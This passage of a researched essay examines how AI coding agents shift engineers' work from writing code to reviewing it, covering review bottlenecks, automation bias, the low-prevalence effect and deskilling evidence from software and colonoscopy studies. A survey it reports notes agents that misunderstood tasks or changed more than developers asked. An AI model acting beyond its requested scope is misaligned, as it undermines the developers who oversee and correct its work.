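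The effect on attention may last longer, and it matters most for the bugs that a good AI reviewer still misses. If the person checks only the code that the agent flags, the pair will miss every bug the agent misses. Opus 5 missed about 28 percent of the bugs, while the earlier estimate for a pair in which the person reads with full care was 18 percent.

Tufano and colleagues recommend that people review the code first and read the AI's comments afterwards, but they did not test that order. They also acknowledge that their experiment, with only 24 reviews in each condition, may have been too small to detect real differences.

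Developers may not like that advice. According to *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the company WirelessCar generally preferred to get an AI's review at the start instead of asking for help as they went. Their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

Labels can also affect where reviewers look. In the eye-tracking study *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written, though looking longer doesn't necessarily mean finding more faults. Even developers who said they had not changed their approach tended to give the labelled parts a quick extra look, so surveys of how people review AI-written code may miss some of what they do.

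### When faults are rare

Faults were common in all the experiments that measured people's judgement. About half of the postconditions were wrong, as were four of the five programs in each TiCoder task. Every program in the study by Tufano and colleagues contained at least one planted fault. Reviewers at work may see many sound changes before they encounter a serious fault.

Psychologists have studied how rarity affects *visual search*, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-rayed bag or a letter T among Ls. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, write that people can go from missing 10 percent of targets to missing 30 or 40 percent just because targets become rare. They combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between searches where about half the images contained a target and searches where few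 did, usually 2 to 5 percent.

Caruso and colleagues found that people require much more evidence before they report a target when targets are rare, but found no reliable change in their ability to tell targets from other things. People therefore raise fewer false alarms but miss more targets. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the true effect may be smaller than the combined estimate.

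Training doesn't seem to protect people from the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that radiologists and airport security staff are susceptible too, and calls the effect stubborn. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting short periods with many targets and telling people how they did, but it also increased false alarms.

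Suppose again that 10 of 100 specifications are wrong, but that the reviewer accepts more readily because wrong ones are rare. If this shift were as large as one that raises missed targets from 10 to 30 percent, the reviewer would accept about 92 percent of the right specifications and 78 percent of the wrong ones. The team would then use 83 right specifications and 8 wrong ones. Almost 9 percent of the specifications in use would be wrong, compared with 7 percent in the earlier calculation and 10 percent with no review.

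That is only an illustration, because none of these experiments involved code. A visual search often takes seconds, and the person knows what the target looks like. Code reviewers have to work out what a program does, and a fault can take almost any form.

Reviewers also seldom learn immediately whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people got feedback after every image, so laboratory results may overstate the effect for work without such feedback. In some experiments where people classified items one at a time without feedback, the effect reversed, and they began to count more things as members of the rare category. Code reviewers might similarly start to treat trivial matters as faults when real faults become rare.

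But rarity can make people miss targets even when they get no feedback. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people each search for a T among Ls 1,420 times, without telling them whether they were right. People who were shown a T in 10 percent of searches missed it more often than those who were shown one in half. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering explained much of the difference between the groups. This explanation applies to code review more easily than the others, since people's minds can wander during any long run of uneventful checking.

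If the rarity of faults does affect code reviewers, a team can help them by raising the share of faulty changes they see. It could plant known faults among the real changes, or let automated checks approve the safest changes and send people the rest. Vercel's reviewers raised security concerns more often after the company began approving the safest changes automatically, but they also had far fewer changes to read, which may fully explain the increase.

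## How the scarce skill moved from writing code to judging it

Teams depend on this imperfect judgement more than they used to, because AI has made code easy to write, but a person or a tool still has to decide whether each additional change is good.

### Why a cheap step makes the next one valuable

Suppose a team can write 10 changes a week and review 12. It ships 10, and it can ship more only by writing faster. Then it gets agents that write eight times as fast, so it can write 80 changes a week. It can still review only 12, so it ships 12, a fifth more than before. More writing time would no longer increase output, but the team could ship another change for each additional one it was able to review.

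Computer scientists call this effect Amdahl's law: the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human code review became a bottleneck at the company in this way. MIT Sloan, a business school, describes a more general model by its researcher Catalini, in which the cost of automating work falls sharply while the cost of human verification hardly falls. In such a model, human judgement stays scarce only while machines can't verify the work. If agents could review as well as people, review would become cheap too, and the limit would move to another step, perhaps deciding what to build.

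Evidence of a review bottleneck also comes from outside Anthropic. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied work records from 718 companies. Because the companies adopted AI tools at different times, the two economists could compare those that had adopted the tools with those that hadn't yet. Agents made coding more productive, but the companies' software output did not rise to match. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The team in the example might therefore review fewer than 12 changes a week once agents write them. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports that the paper's November update covers 720,542 engineers at 655 companies, with data up to August 2026.

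### How much code AI now writes

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged at Anthropic, up from a few percent before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The company's leaders have estimated the share at 90 percent or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024.

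Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In March 2026, 130 of its research staff gave a median estimate that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that eight times as much code implies that coding agents at least doubled a researcher's total output. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with the analysis. Even if productivity has risen much less than the number of lines, that number matters to reviewers, because anyone who reviews a long-winded function line by line has to read all of it, including the extra lines that add nothing to the product.

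Most companies have probably seen a smaller increase. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for that audience. Half said the number of changes per developer had risen by at least 25 percent since they adopted AI tools. Forty-five percent named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, though the survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review.

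Even so, the total is growing quickly. Developers and their agents made about a billion *commits*, or saved sets of edits, on GitHub in 2025. By mid-2026 they were making 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year.

### Four hours of review at eight times the volume

Suppose an engineer used to spend four hours a week reviewing colleagues' code. If those colleagues now produce eight times as much and nothing else changes, reviewing it takes 32 hours. The time saved on writing code may not make up for the extra 28 hours of review. An engineer who used to write code for 20 hours a week and now writes none would still be eight hours short.

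To get back to four hours, the team has to make review faster, narrower or automated, or combine the three. Here each measure halves the work:

```text
nothing changes:                                  4 × 8  = 32 hours
faster: each line takes half as long to check     32 ÷ 2 = 16 hours
narrower: people check only design and risks      16 ÷ 2 =  8 hours
automated: agents alone approve half the code      8 ÷ 2 =  4 hours
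```

The halvings are only illustrative, and the last is optimistic because agents would presumably get the easier half of the code, leaving people with the half that takes longer. Each measure also has a drawback. For instance, a reviewer who looks only at design won't catch a wrong number in a formula.

Some developers also save time by approving agent-written code they don't fully understand. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and half agreed that they sometimes did this because rewriting the code would take too long.

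### What engineers do instead of writing

In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) questioned professional engineers who used AI assistants, first in October 2024 and again in April 2025. The first round had 158 participants and the second had 101, with 95 taking part in both. In the second round, 82 percent said they spent less time writing code when they used AI, and 2 percent said they spent more. Among those who answered twice, the balance of work had shifted from creating code towards verifying it.

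Yet participants reported spending only slightly more time on code review, and less on testing. Vella and Blincoe suggest that engineers do a lot of checking that they don't think of as review, such as deciding whether to accept a suggestion in code they are still writing. They propose calling the new work *supervisory engineering work*, and divide it into three activities:

- directing the AI, by stating what the code should do, supplying context and trying again when the result is wrong
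- evaluating what it produces
- correcting errors and fitting the code into the existing program.

Directing the AI starts before there is any code to review, so a company that measures only review time will underestimate how much work supervision takes. The category is still a proposal based on engineers' descriptions of their work, and nobody timed the activities. The study also left out people who had given up on AI, and it predates agents that work alone for hours.

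For *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed five practitioners, one of them a co-author. The technical head of one small team said that reviewing an AI-written implementation by hand took three to four times as long as generating it. He also estimated that two-thirds of the team's time went into refining specifications. Experienced teams had always worked on specifications, he said, but mistakes in them now matter more because a model will implement a weak specification that an experienced engineer would question.

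Stolze and Strässle call the resulting arrangement *layered supervision*. Written plans and instructions guide the agent before it starts, automatic checks reject code that breaks a rule, and people handle whatever is left. They pay less attention to individual lines and more to the program's structure and whether someone could diagnose a failure. How closely they look depends on how much harm a mistake could do. A short-lived prototype may not need anyone to understand its code, but someone should understand every statement that moves a company's data to a new database.

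One manager said that when checking fell behind, AI-written changes piled up for several months before the team discovered serious problems in the design. The team had to throw away a substantial feature and rebuild it. He thought they might have noticed the problems earlier without AI, because they would have produced less code.

In a larger survey by Wu and colleagues, from August and September 2026, 69 percent of respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. But 56 percent still inspected the changed lines. Sixty-three percent compared the result with the requirements, 53 percent tried to understand the approach behind the change, and only 38 percent relied on automated tests.

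The respondents interrupted agents mostly because of how the agents understood the job. Sixty-five percent had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51 percent because it changed more than they had asked, but only 34 percent because it was about to run a risky command. The respondents were volunteers, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, hurried or suspicious ones, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

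### Five parts of judgement

"Judgement" covers several abilities, and people learned only some of them by writing code. Suppose an online shop wants an agent to add a way for customers to cancel orders.

| Part of judgement | Example | Where people traditionally learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to build | Should the shop add a cancel button, or fix the slow deliveries that make people cancel? | Mostly from customers and the business |
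| Stating acceptance criteria | Customers can cancel until the parcel leaves the warehouse, and they get the full price back | From users, and partly from coding |
| Noticing what is missing | The code refunds the customer but never returns the item to stock | Largely from writing and repairing code |
| Ranking risk | A wrong refund matters more than a badly worded button | Partly from code that failed, partly from the business |
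| Deciding when evidence suffices | Do 50 passing tests justify a release to everyone, or only to a few customers? | Partly from testing and debugging, partly from knowing what a failure would cost |

None of these surveys measured where engineers learned each part, but the way programmers work gives some clues. Choosing what to build was often the job of product managers, who decided which ideas deserved expensive engineering time. Harjot Gill, who runs CodeRabbit, told Kerner that this filter has gone and "review is the only gate left". His company sells reviews, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but teams do have one less reason to choose carefully when code costs less to produce. Anthropic says its employees now produce far more ideas and tools than it can pursue, which makes choosing among them more valuable.

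Programmers worked out more of the acceptance criteria when they wrote the code themselves. A programmer writing a refund function has to decide what happens if the customer paid partly with a voucher, and can stop to ask. An agent may pick an answer without asking, so someone has to think of the voucher beforehand or notice the problem afterwards.

Noticing what is missing probably depends most on experience writing code. If the agent's code cancels an order but doesn't return the item to stock, none of the changed lines will look wrong. A programmer who once made the same mistake may think to look for it. Coding isn't the only way to learn this either, since a warehouse worker who has never written a program but knows what should happen to a cancelled order may also think to look.

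People who are careful about code aren't necessarily careful about other risks. An agent may ask permission to run a command or read a file of passwords, and these actions may leave no trace in the finished code. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, about half of the developers said they carefully checked all or nearly all of their agents' code. Of these, 61 percent often let at least one kind of action through without a close look, compared with 67 percent of the other developers. The difference could easily be due to chance.

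How much freedom respondents gave their agents also depended much more on the developer than on the kind of work. Differences between developers explained 27.6 percent of the variation in their ratings, and differences between activities such as planning and testing explained 2.1 percent. Developers may therefore be deciding more by habit than by risk, although the same activity can be harmless in one project and dangerous in another.

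Debugging teaches people how a program can pass its tests and still be wrong, which helps them decide when they have enough evidence to trust it. But someone reviewing a shop's refund software also needs to know how much a wrong refund would cost the shop and how many it could tolerate, which debugging doesn't teach.

Careers at Anthropic have followed a similar path from doing to judging. New employees carry out tasks that others specify, such as repairing an export button. Later they receive a goal and design the solution, and the most senior decide which problems are worth solving. This fits the idea that doing the work teaches judgement, but companies also give beginners small tasks because mistakes on them do little harm. Developers seem to think that practice matters. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51 percent said they chose to work without an agent when they wanted to understand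 a problem deeply or practise a skill. If they are right, people who stop writing code may lose some of the judgement they need to review it.

### Whether judgement will stay scarce

Reading code may be losing importance too. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026) asked 48 people, mostly software engineers, how well 26 statements described their programming with and without AI. The table gives some of the average ratings on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

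| Statement, shortened | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| I have control over the code's design | 4.54 | 3.38 |
| I break a large problem into smaller parts before writing code | 4.23 | 3.67 |
| I review other developers' code in pull requests | 3.92 | 3.25 |
| I find and fix bugs | 4.15 | 4.04 |
| I refactor and restructure existing code | 3.92 | 4.04 |
| I write large blocks of original code from scratch | 3.44 | 3.52 |

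The first three differences are statistically significant and the last three are not. Eighteen people rated reviewing lower with AI, 30 rated it the same, and nobody rated it higher. Mali and colleagues conclude that developers are trusting AI-written code more, and that both reading and writing code are becoming less relevant.

That conclusion goes further than the question, which was about *other developers'* code. Someone who reads an agent's work all day before submitting it could truthfully report reviewing colleagues' code less. The result for original code is also hard to reconcile with the 82 percent in the Auckland study who spent less time writing. Some respondents may have counted code that AI wrote for them, since the survey didn't define programming with AI. Respondents were also comparing their present work partly with memories of how they used to work.

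Even so, the lower ratings for control over design and for breaking problems down suggest that AI may not leave people with all the higher-level work, since agents can take over some of that too. People may also be reading more code in total but a smaller share of what their teams produce, which would explain why reviewers feel overloaded even as reading matters less to the average change.

AI already ranks some risks. Clinton describes a tool at Anthropic that reads the plan for a new project, compares it with known attack methods and the company's past decisions, and rates the risk. Once the security team trusted these ratings, it let other teams approve their own projects if Claude rated the risk low enough.

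Anthropic has also tested whether its models can choose the next step in an investigation, such as finding out why a training run keeps crashing. It selected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It gave each model only the work up to that point and asked it to propose the next step. Another Claude model, given the session's outcome, judged whether the proposal or the researcher's choice was better. It judged the proposal better 51 percent of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64 percent of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

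Those moments favoured the models because the researcher had gone wrong in all of them. In 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Researchers don't know at the time which kind of moment they are in. A model with this record could be useful for a second opinion, but a researcher who always followed its advice would replace many good decisions in order to avoid the bad ones.

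Anthropic says Claude still falls well short of people in choosing goals, but that this ability may improve as others have. If it does, the shop's owner may get better advice from a model than from any engineer on whether to add a cancel button. The owner would still have to decide whether to take the advice, but only because the shop is theirs, since good judgement would no longer be hard to find.

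## What happens to reviewers' skill when they stop writing code

Developers who put their agent aside to practise coding assume that a skill fades without use. *Deskilling* is when someone loses a skill because they stopped practising it. An engineer who repaired programs for fifteen years might leave all the coding to agents and gradually get worse at spotting faults. *Never-skilling* is when a novice doesn't acquire a skill because a tool did the work that would have taught it. A graduate whose agents write all the code from the first day at work may never learn to spot those faults.

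To detect deskilling, researchers have to test the same experts before and after a change in how they work. To detect never-skilling, they can compare learners who have an AI tool with learners who don't. Most of the evidence from software concerns learners, and the best evidence on experts comes from medicine.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) applies the division separately to each field a person works in, so an experienced professional counts as a learner when picking up an unfamiliar library. Because languages and libraries keep changing, a senior engineer could lose an old skill and fail to gain a new one in the same year.

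### A trial with an unfamiliar library

The strongest evidence on learners in software comes from *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), which reports a randomised trial with 52 software engineers, most of them junior. All had used Python at least weekly for over a year, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that keep several tasks going at once. One group had an AI assistant that could read their code and write a correct solution on request, while the other group coded by hand.

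After a ten-minute warm-up, everyone had 35 minutes to build two small features with Trio. They knew a quiz was coming, but the researchers encouraged them to work as fast as possible. They then took the 25-minute quiz without AI.

The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz, and the hand-coding group averaged 67 percent. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. The AI group finished in 23 minutes and the hand-coding group in 25, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Several people used much of the time they saved on coding to talk with the assistant, writing up to 15 queries over as long as 11 minutes.

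The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which asked participants to find an error and explain it. Anthropic, which published the study, suggests this is because people who coded by hand made more errors, including misunderstandings of Trio that the quiz covered, and had to fix them on their own. The trial didn't test this explanation, but it fits the idea that programmers learn to recognise errors by making them.

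This is evidence of never-skilling, since the participants had no knowledge of Trio to lose. But the study covered a single sitting, and participants took the quiz minutes after the task. The AI group might have caught up on a second project, or the hand coders might have lost their advantage within a month. The assistant also worked through a chat window, whereas an agent that writes the whole change leaves a learner with even less to do, so the effect might be larger with the tools engineers use now.

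### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group's screens and sorted 24 people by how they had used the assistant.

| What participants did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
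| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had the AI check the code and fix its errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

Weighted by group size, the scores of the twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69 percent, slightly more than those of the people who coded by hand. The other twelve averaged about 33 percent. Comparing the top twelve with everyone who coded by hand is unfair, because it sets the best half of one group against the whole of another. It therefore doesn't show that AI does no harm to people who ask it good questions.

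The participants also chose their own way of working. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that the trial shows AI caused the lower average score, but that the contrast between patterns of working is only descriptive. Someone curious about how a library works may ask more questions, and would have remembered more even without asking them.

The bottom row is the most worrying for code review. Those four people used the AI to find and fix faults, as many reviewers now do, and they were the slowest and scored lowest on the quiz afterwards. But four people is a very small sample, and they may have asked for so much help because they were struggling.

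### Understanding code that an assistant wrote

Other experiments tested how well people understood a particular program, which isn't the same as a lasting skill. But people practise reading code by working out how programs function, so an assistant that lets them skip this work could also slow their learning.

In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), Qiao, Shihab and colleagues had 15 graduate students add two similar features to an unfamiliar sports web application of 3,818 lines. The students had 30 minutes for each feature and built the first without GitHub's Copilot assistant and the second with it. With Copilot, they finished the first part of the feature in half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 tests, compared with 4.2 without it.

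After each feature, they answered questions about the application, such as what would happen if someone removed a certain piece of code. They scored 52 percent without Copilot and 48 percent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first solution but scored only 5 out of 15 on the questions.

Every student worked on the first feature without Copilot and the second with it. By the second feature they already knew the application a little, which should have raised their scores, so the order may hide some harm done by Copilot. Tiredness could instead have lowered their scores on the second feature. Still, the students got much more done with Copilot and understood the application about as well as without it, which many employers would consider a good result.

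In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people found more planted errors in a method they had written than in one they had produced with a chat model. In a third condition, participants searched for errors in a method they had never seen, after reading only a description of its task.

| Code that participants searched | Planted errors found | Average time searching | Marked lines that contained no planted error |
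|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
| Produced with the chat model | 80% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

Prompting a model and fitting its answer into a program therefore seems to give people much of the understanding they would get from writing the code. It also saved them about ten minutes of programming, though they then took half a minute longer to search for errors and missed more of them. Memory explains part of the difference. Participants said they had recognised 59 percent of the errors they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34 percent in the chat model's code.

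A colleague who reviews the change starts from the bottom row. If an agent did all the work and the person who prompted it barely looked at the result, that person may start there too.

How much of the work an agent takes over seems to matter too. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built a website with either a coding agent or a chatbot. The agent users did substantially worse on questions about what their own code contained and what it was for.

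### Authorship, reading and seniority

Experience might protect people from this loss of understanding. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, mostly software engineers, and watched 14 developers build a small web application with their own AI tools. Partway through each session, the researchers asked the developer to explain, repair or change part of the application.

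Developers who had written the critical code found the right file immediately. One who had deliberately read the name of every generated function also found it quickly. Two others had typed almost nothing but were just as fast; their teams had given the agent shared instructions that made it arrange code in a familiar way. Three people couldn't find the code.

Latif and colleagues conclude that understanding depended on having written or read the code, or on shared conventions, and not on seniority. They may be right, but 14 people are too few to show that seniority doesn't matter, and the three who couldn't find the critical code were all juniors. Better evidence for their conclusion is that another junior, who had written that code, found it as fast as anyone.

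In the survey, about half of people with eight or more years of programming experience said they read every line of AI-written code thoroughly before running it, compared with only about one in ten of those with up to seven years. Learning to program before AI assistants existed doesn't seem to explain the difference, because people with four to seven years' experience mostly started before chat assistants became common, yet read no more thoroughly than beginners. Senior engineers may read more because they have learned what problems unread code can cause, or because they are responsible for the code.

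People who reported reading more carefully also reported accepting fewer changes that later turned out to contain subtle bugs. All of these answers are self-reported, so general conscientiousness could explain the whole pattern, and the survey can't show that reading maintained anyone's skill.

Oertel and colleagues found that, among people who rated their own programming skill equally, each additional year of professional work was associated with about 5 percent more time per error found. This is weak evidence, since many of the 35 participants were students, but it doesn't support the idea that years in the job are enough.

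### Polish doctors before and after AI

The most discussed evidence on what happens to experts' skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of skill is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviewed the research on AI and doctors' diagnostic skill and found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues.

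Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, describes the study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced a system that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used the system. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before and the three months after the system arrived.

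```text
before AI arrived:  795 unaided examinations, 28.4% found an adenoma
after AI arrived:   648 unaided examinations, 22.4% found an adenoma
```

With a fall of this size, doctors would find adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000 examinations. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of 28 years' experience. Two of the researchers, Budzyń and Romańczyk, told GI & Hepatology News, in an article on The Hospitalist's website, that they had not expected such a large and consistent drop after "long-term AI use". However, the comparison covers only the first three months, which is a short time to lose a skill built over decades.

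### Other explanations for the fall

Other things changed besides the doctors' skill. In comments published by the Science Media Centre, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced. Doctors who examine nearly twice as many patients may find less in each because they are rushed or tired. Allan Tucker, another expert the Centre consulted, mentioned major changes to the endoscopy department midway through the study.

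The patients also differed. Women made up 62 percent before and 55 percent after, and more patients had sedation in the later period. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for measured differences like these and still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma had fallen by 31 percent. Zhou thinks other, unmeasured differences probably remain. She also notes that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find.

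The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. According to Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* (2025), doctors using the system found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided before it was introduced. In a combined analysis of 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, AI raised the rate from 36.7 to 44.7 percent. If the Polish doctors had lost only their unaided skill, their rate with AI should have stayed high. They may have become so much less attentive that the system couldn't make up for it, but a heavier workload or a different mix of patients would also lower the rates with and without AI.

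Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. They may have looked around less because they had got used to waiting for a mark to appear on the screen. In an eye-tracking study that Zhou cites, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when the system was on. A habit like that could disappear within days of switching the system off, whereas a lost skill would take training to rebuild.

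### A Norwegian trial that found no loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, tested what happens after doctors stop using AI. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (growth) of 5 millimetres or more.

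| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced (over 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the system was gone than before it was introduced. Six doctors found less at the end, five found more and two found about the same. For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with anything from 24 percent lower odds of finding a polyp to 12 percent higher. That range allows for a modest loss but not one as large as the Polish estimate, although the two studies counted different things.

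Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the unaided examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using the system. The experienced doctors in their study also gained nothing from the system while they had it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

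The less experienced doctors showed no sign of never-skilling, since their rate was slightly higher after AI than before. But they were gaining experience throughout, and the improvement almost disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients. Three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

Other studies had similar results. Okumura and colleagues, as described by Pedersen and colleagues, followed doctors for three years after AI was introduced and found no decline in their unaided detection rates. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this a reassuring signal, though three years of ordinary practice could have masked a loss. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six doctors after their training and concluded that those who had trained with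 AI performed better later. Six doctors are too few to settle the matter. A tool that points at a growth while the learner is looking may teach the learner to recognize growths, but an assistant that writes a learner's code doesn't point out what to look for in this way.

### What carries over to software

These doctors all kept performing colonoscopies, and AI took over only part of the visual examination. Their closest counterpart in software is a reviewer who reads some changes with an AI's comments and others without, not an engineer who gives up writing code. If the Polish result reflects a real effect, that reviewer might find fewer faults in the changes they read without AI. The developers in the study by Tufano and colleagues kept to the lines that GPT-4 had flagged, much as the doctors in the eye-tracking study had done with AI.

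An engineer who reviews code but no longer writes it is like a doctor who has stopped performing colonoscopies and only judges recordings of colonoscopies done by a machine. The colonoscopy research does not show whether such a doctor would still notice that the machine had skipped a fold of the bowel.

Reviewing code also depends more on reasoning and less on recognising a shape. The skill could last longer as a result, because an engineer who understands why a refund can fail doesn't have to recognise the failure at a glance. It could also be more fragile, because it depends on detailed knowledge of languages and tools that keep changing.

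### The study that is missing

None of these studies tested how well experienced engineers find faults before and after a long period without coding. A company would need that evidence to decide whether its senior reviewers must keep writing code. Qiao, Oertel and their colleagues measured how well people understood particular programs on one day, and Shen and Tamkin measured what people learned in 35 minutes.

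*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* suggests one reason for the gap. Companies that supply AI tools have usage records for large numbers of people, most of them already skilled, but these records don't show whether anyone's skill is growing or shrinking. Controlled experiments do measure skill, but mostly among students and novices, and they don't follow people for long.

Latif and colleagues found that 28 percent of the developers they surveyed felt their skills were eroding, and Scientific American reports a survey in which 77 percent of US physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Surveys like these can't fill the gap, because people may notice that they write loops more slowly by hand, which hardly matters to a reviewer, without noticing that they have started to miss faults. The programmers who judged postconditions for Kaufman and colleagues were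 about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

A useful study would test experienced engineers, without AI, on programs with planted faults. It would then randomly assign some to keep writing code for part of each week and others to only review and direct agents. After a year, it would test everyone again on new programs of equal difficulty. The group that kept coding is needed because people's performance changes over time for many reasons, a problem that Pedersen and colleagues describe. Few companies would want to run such a trial, since some of their engineers would have to work more slowly for a year. Until someone does, the closest comparison may be with pilots, who leave much of their flying to automation but must still be able to take over.

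### Whether directing agents builds its own skill

Some developers would say that the ability to write code is the wrong skill to worry about. They would argue that an engineer who directs agents reads far more code than one who writes it, sees more designs and mistakes, and learns where models tend to go wrong. On this view, reviewers gain knowledge they need for their work and lose only skills they don't need, such as writing loops.

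Latif and colleagues found that skill with AI tools was partly separate from general engineering experience, which gives the view some support. A developer with fourteen years' experience said he didn't have "much AI literacy", and another with more than twenty found an early session with an agent "humbling". One developer's company now examines how well job applicants write prompts. In Oertel and colleagues' comparison, people who had only directed the model still found errors faster than people who were new to the code, which also supports the view.

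But when Latif and colleagues asked what separates good AI-assisted developers from poor ones, the most common answer was an understanding of the fundamentals. The people who gave that answer had mostly learned the fundamentals by writing code. Experts may well be able to keep and improve their judgement by reading code and directing AI, while beginners who do the same may never develop it. If so, a company's current reviewers could go on doing well for years, and the company would discover its shortage of skilled replacements only when they retired.

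The experiments don't show whether reading alone can teach a beginner. In the study by Qiao and colleagues, the students who understood the application best checked the code 4.7 times as often as the others after writing or inserting some of it, which suggests that active reading helps. But they also spent about twice as much of their time writing code, which may explain why they understood it better. Shen and Tamkin's trial has the same problem. The seven people who asked only conceptual questions wrote the code themselves, ran into many errors and resolved them on their own. Only the five people in the top two rows of the table had the assistant write code and still did well on the quiz.

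Those five people are the most direct evidence that a learner can let AI write the code and still learn from it. They took about four and a half minutes longer than the people who delegated everything, on a task of about twenty minutes, because they stopped to ask how the code worked. An engineer with a long queue of changes to review has a strong reason to skip those questions.

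## How reviewers can be trained without routine coding

When agents write the code, engineers still have to judge it, but they lose the coding practice that taught them how. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the same problem in automated industrial plants. Airlines have dealt with it for decades, so the best evidence on how to keep a rarely used skill comes from pilots.

### Why automation makes the remaining work harder

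Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. An operator who only watches gets no practice at control. After some years, Bainbridge writes, a formerly experienced operator "may now be an inexperienced one". Taking over also requires more skill than usual, because operators do it only when something has already gone wrong.

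Knowledge fades too. People recall most easily what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge doubted that classroom lessons could replace this experience. She also mentioned a worry that automated plants ran well only because their operators had once run them by hand, which later operators would not have done.

Code reviewers are better off in some ways than the operators Bainbridge described. They can usually take an hour over a decision, and they handle code every day instead of watching steady dials. But if a company gives a job to a computer because it decides better than people do, neither reviewers nor operators have a good standard for checking each decision. Bainbridge thought a person in that position could judge only whether the results seemed acceptable overall.

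She proposed that operators take hands-on control for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. She added that operators of the most successful automation may need the most training, because they so rarely have to step in. Better coding agents would likewise give reviewers less practice at finding faults, because fewer would come up in their work.

### What pilots forgot and what they kept

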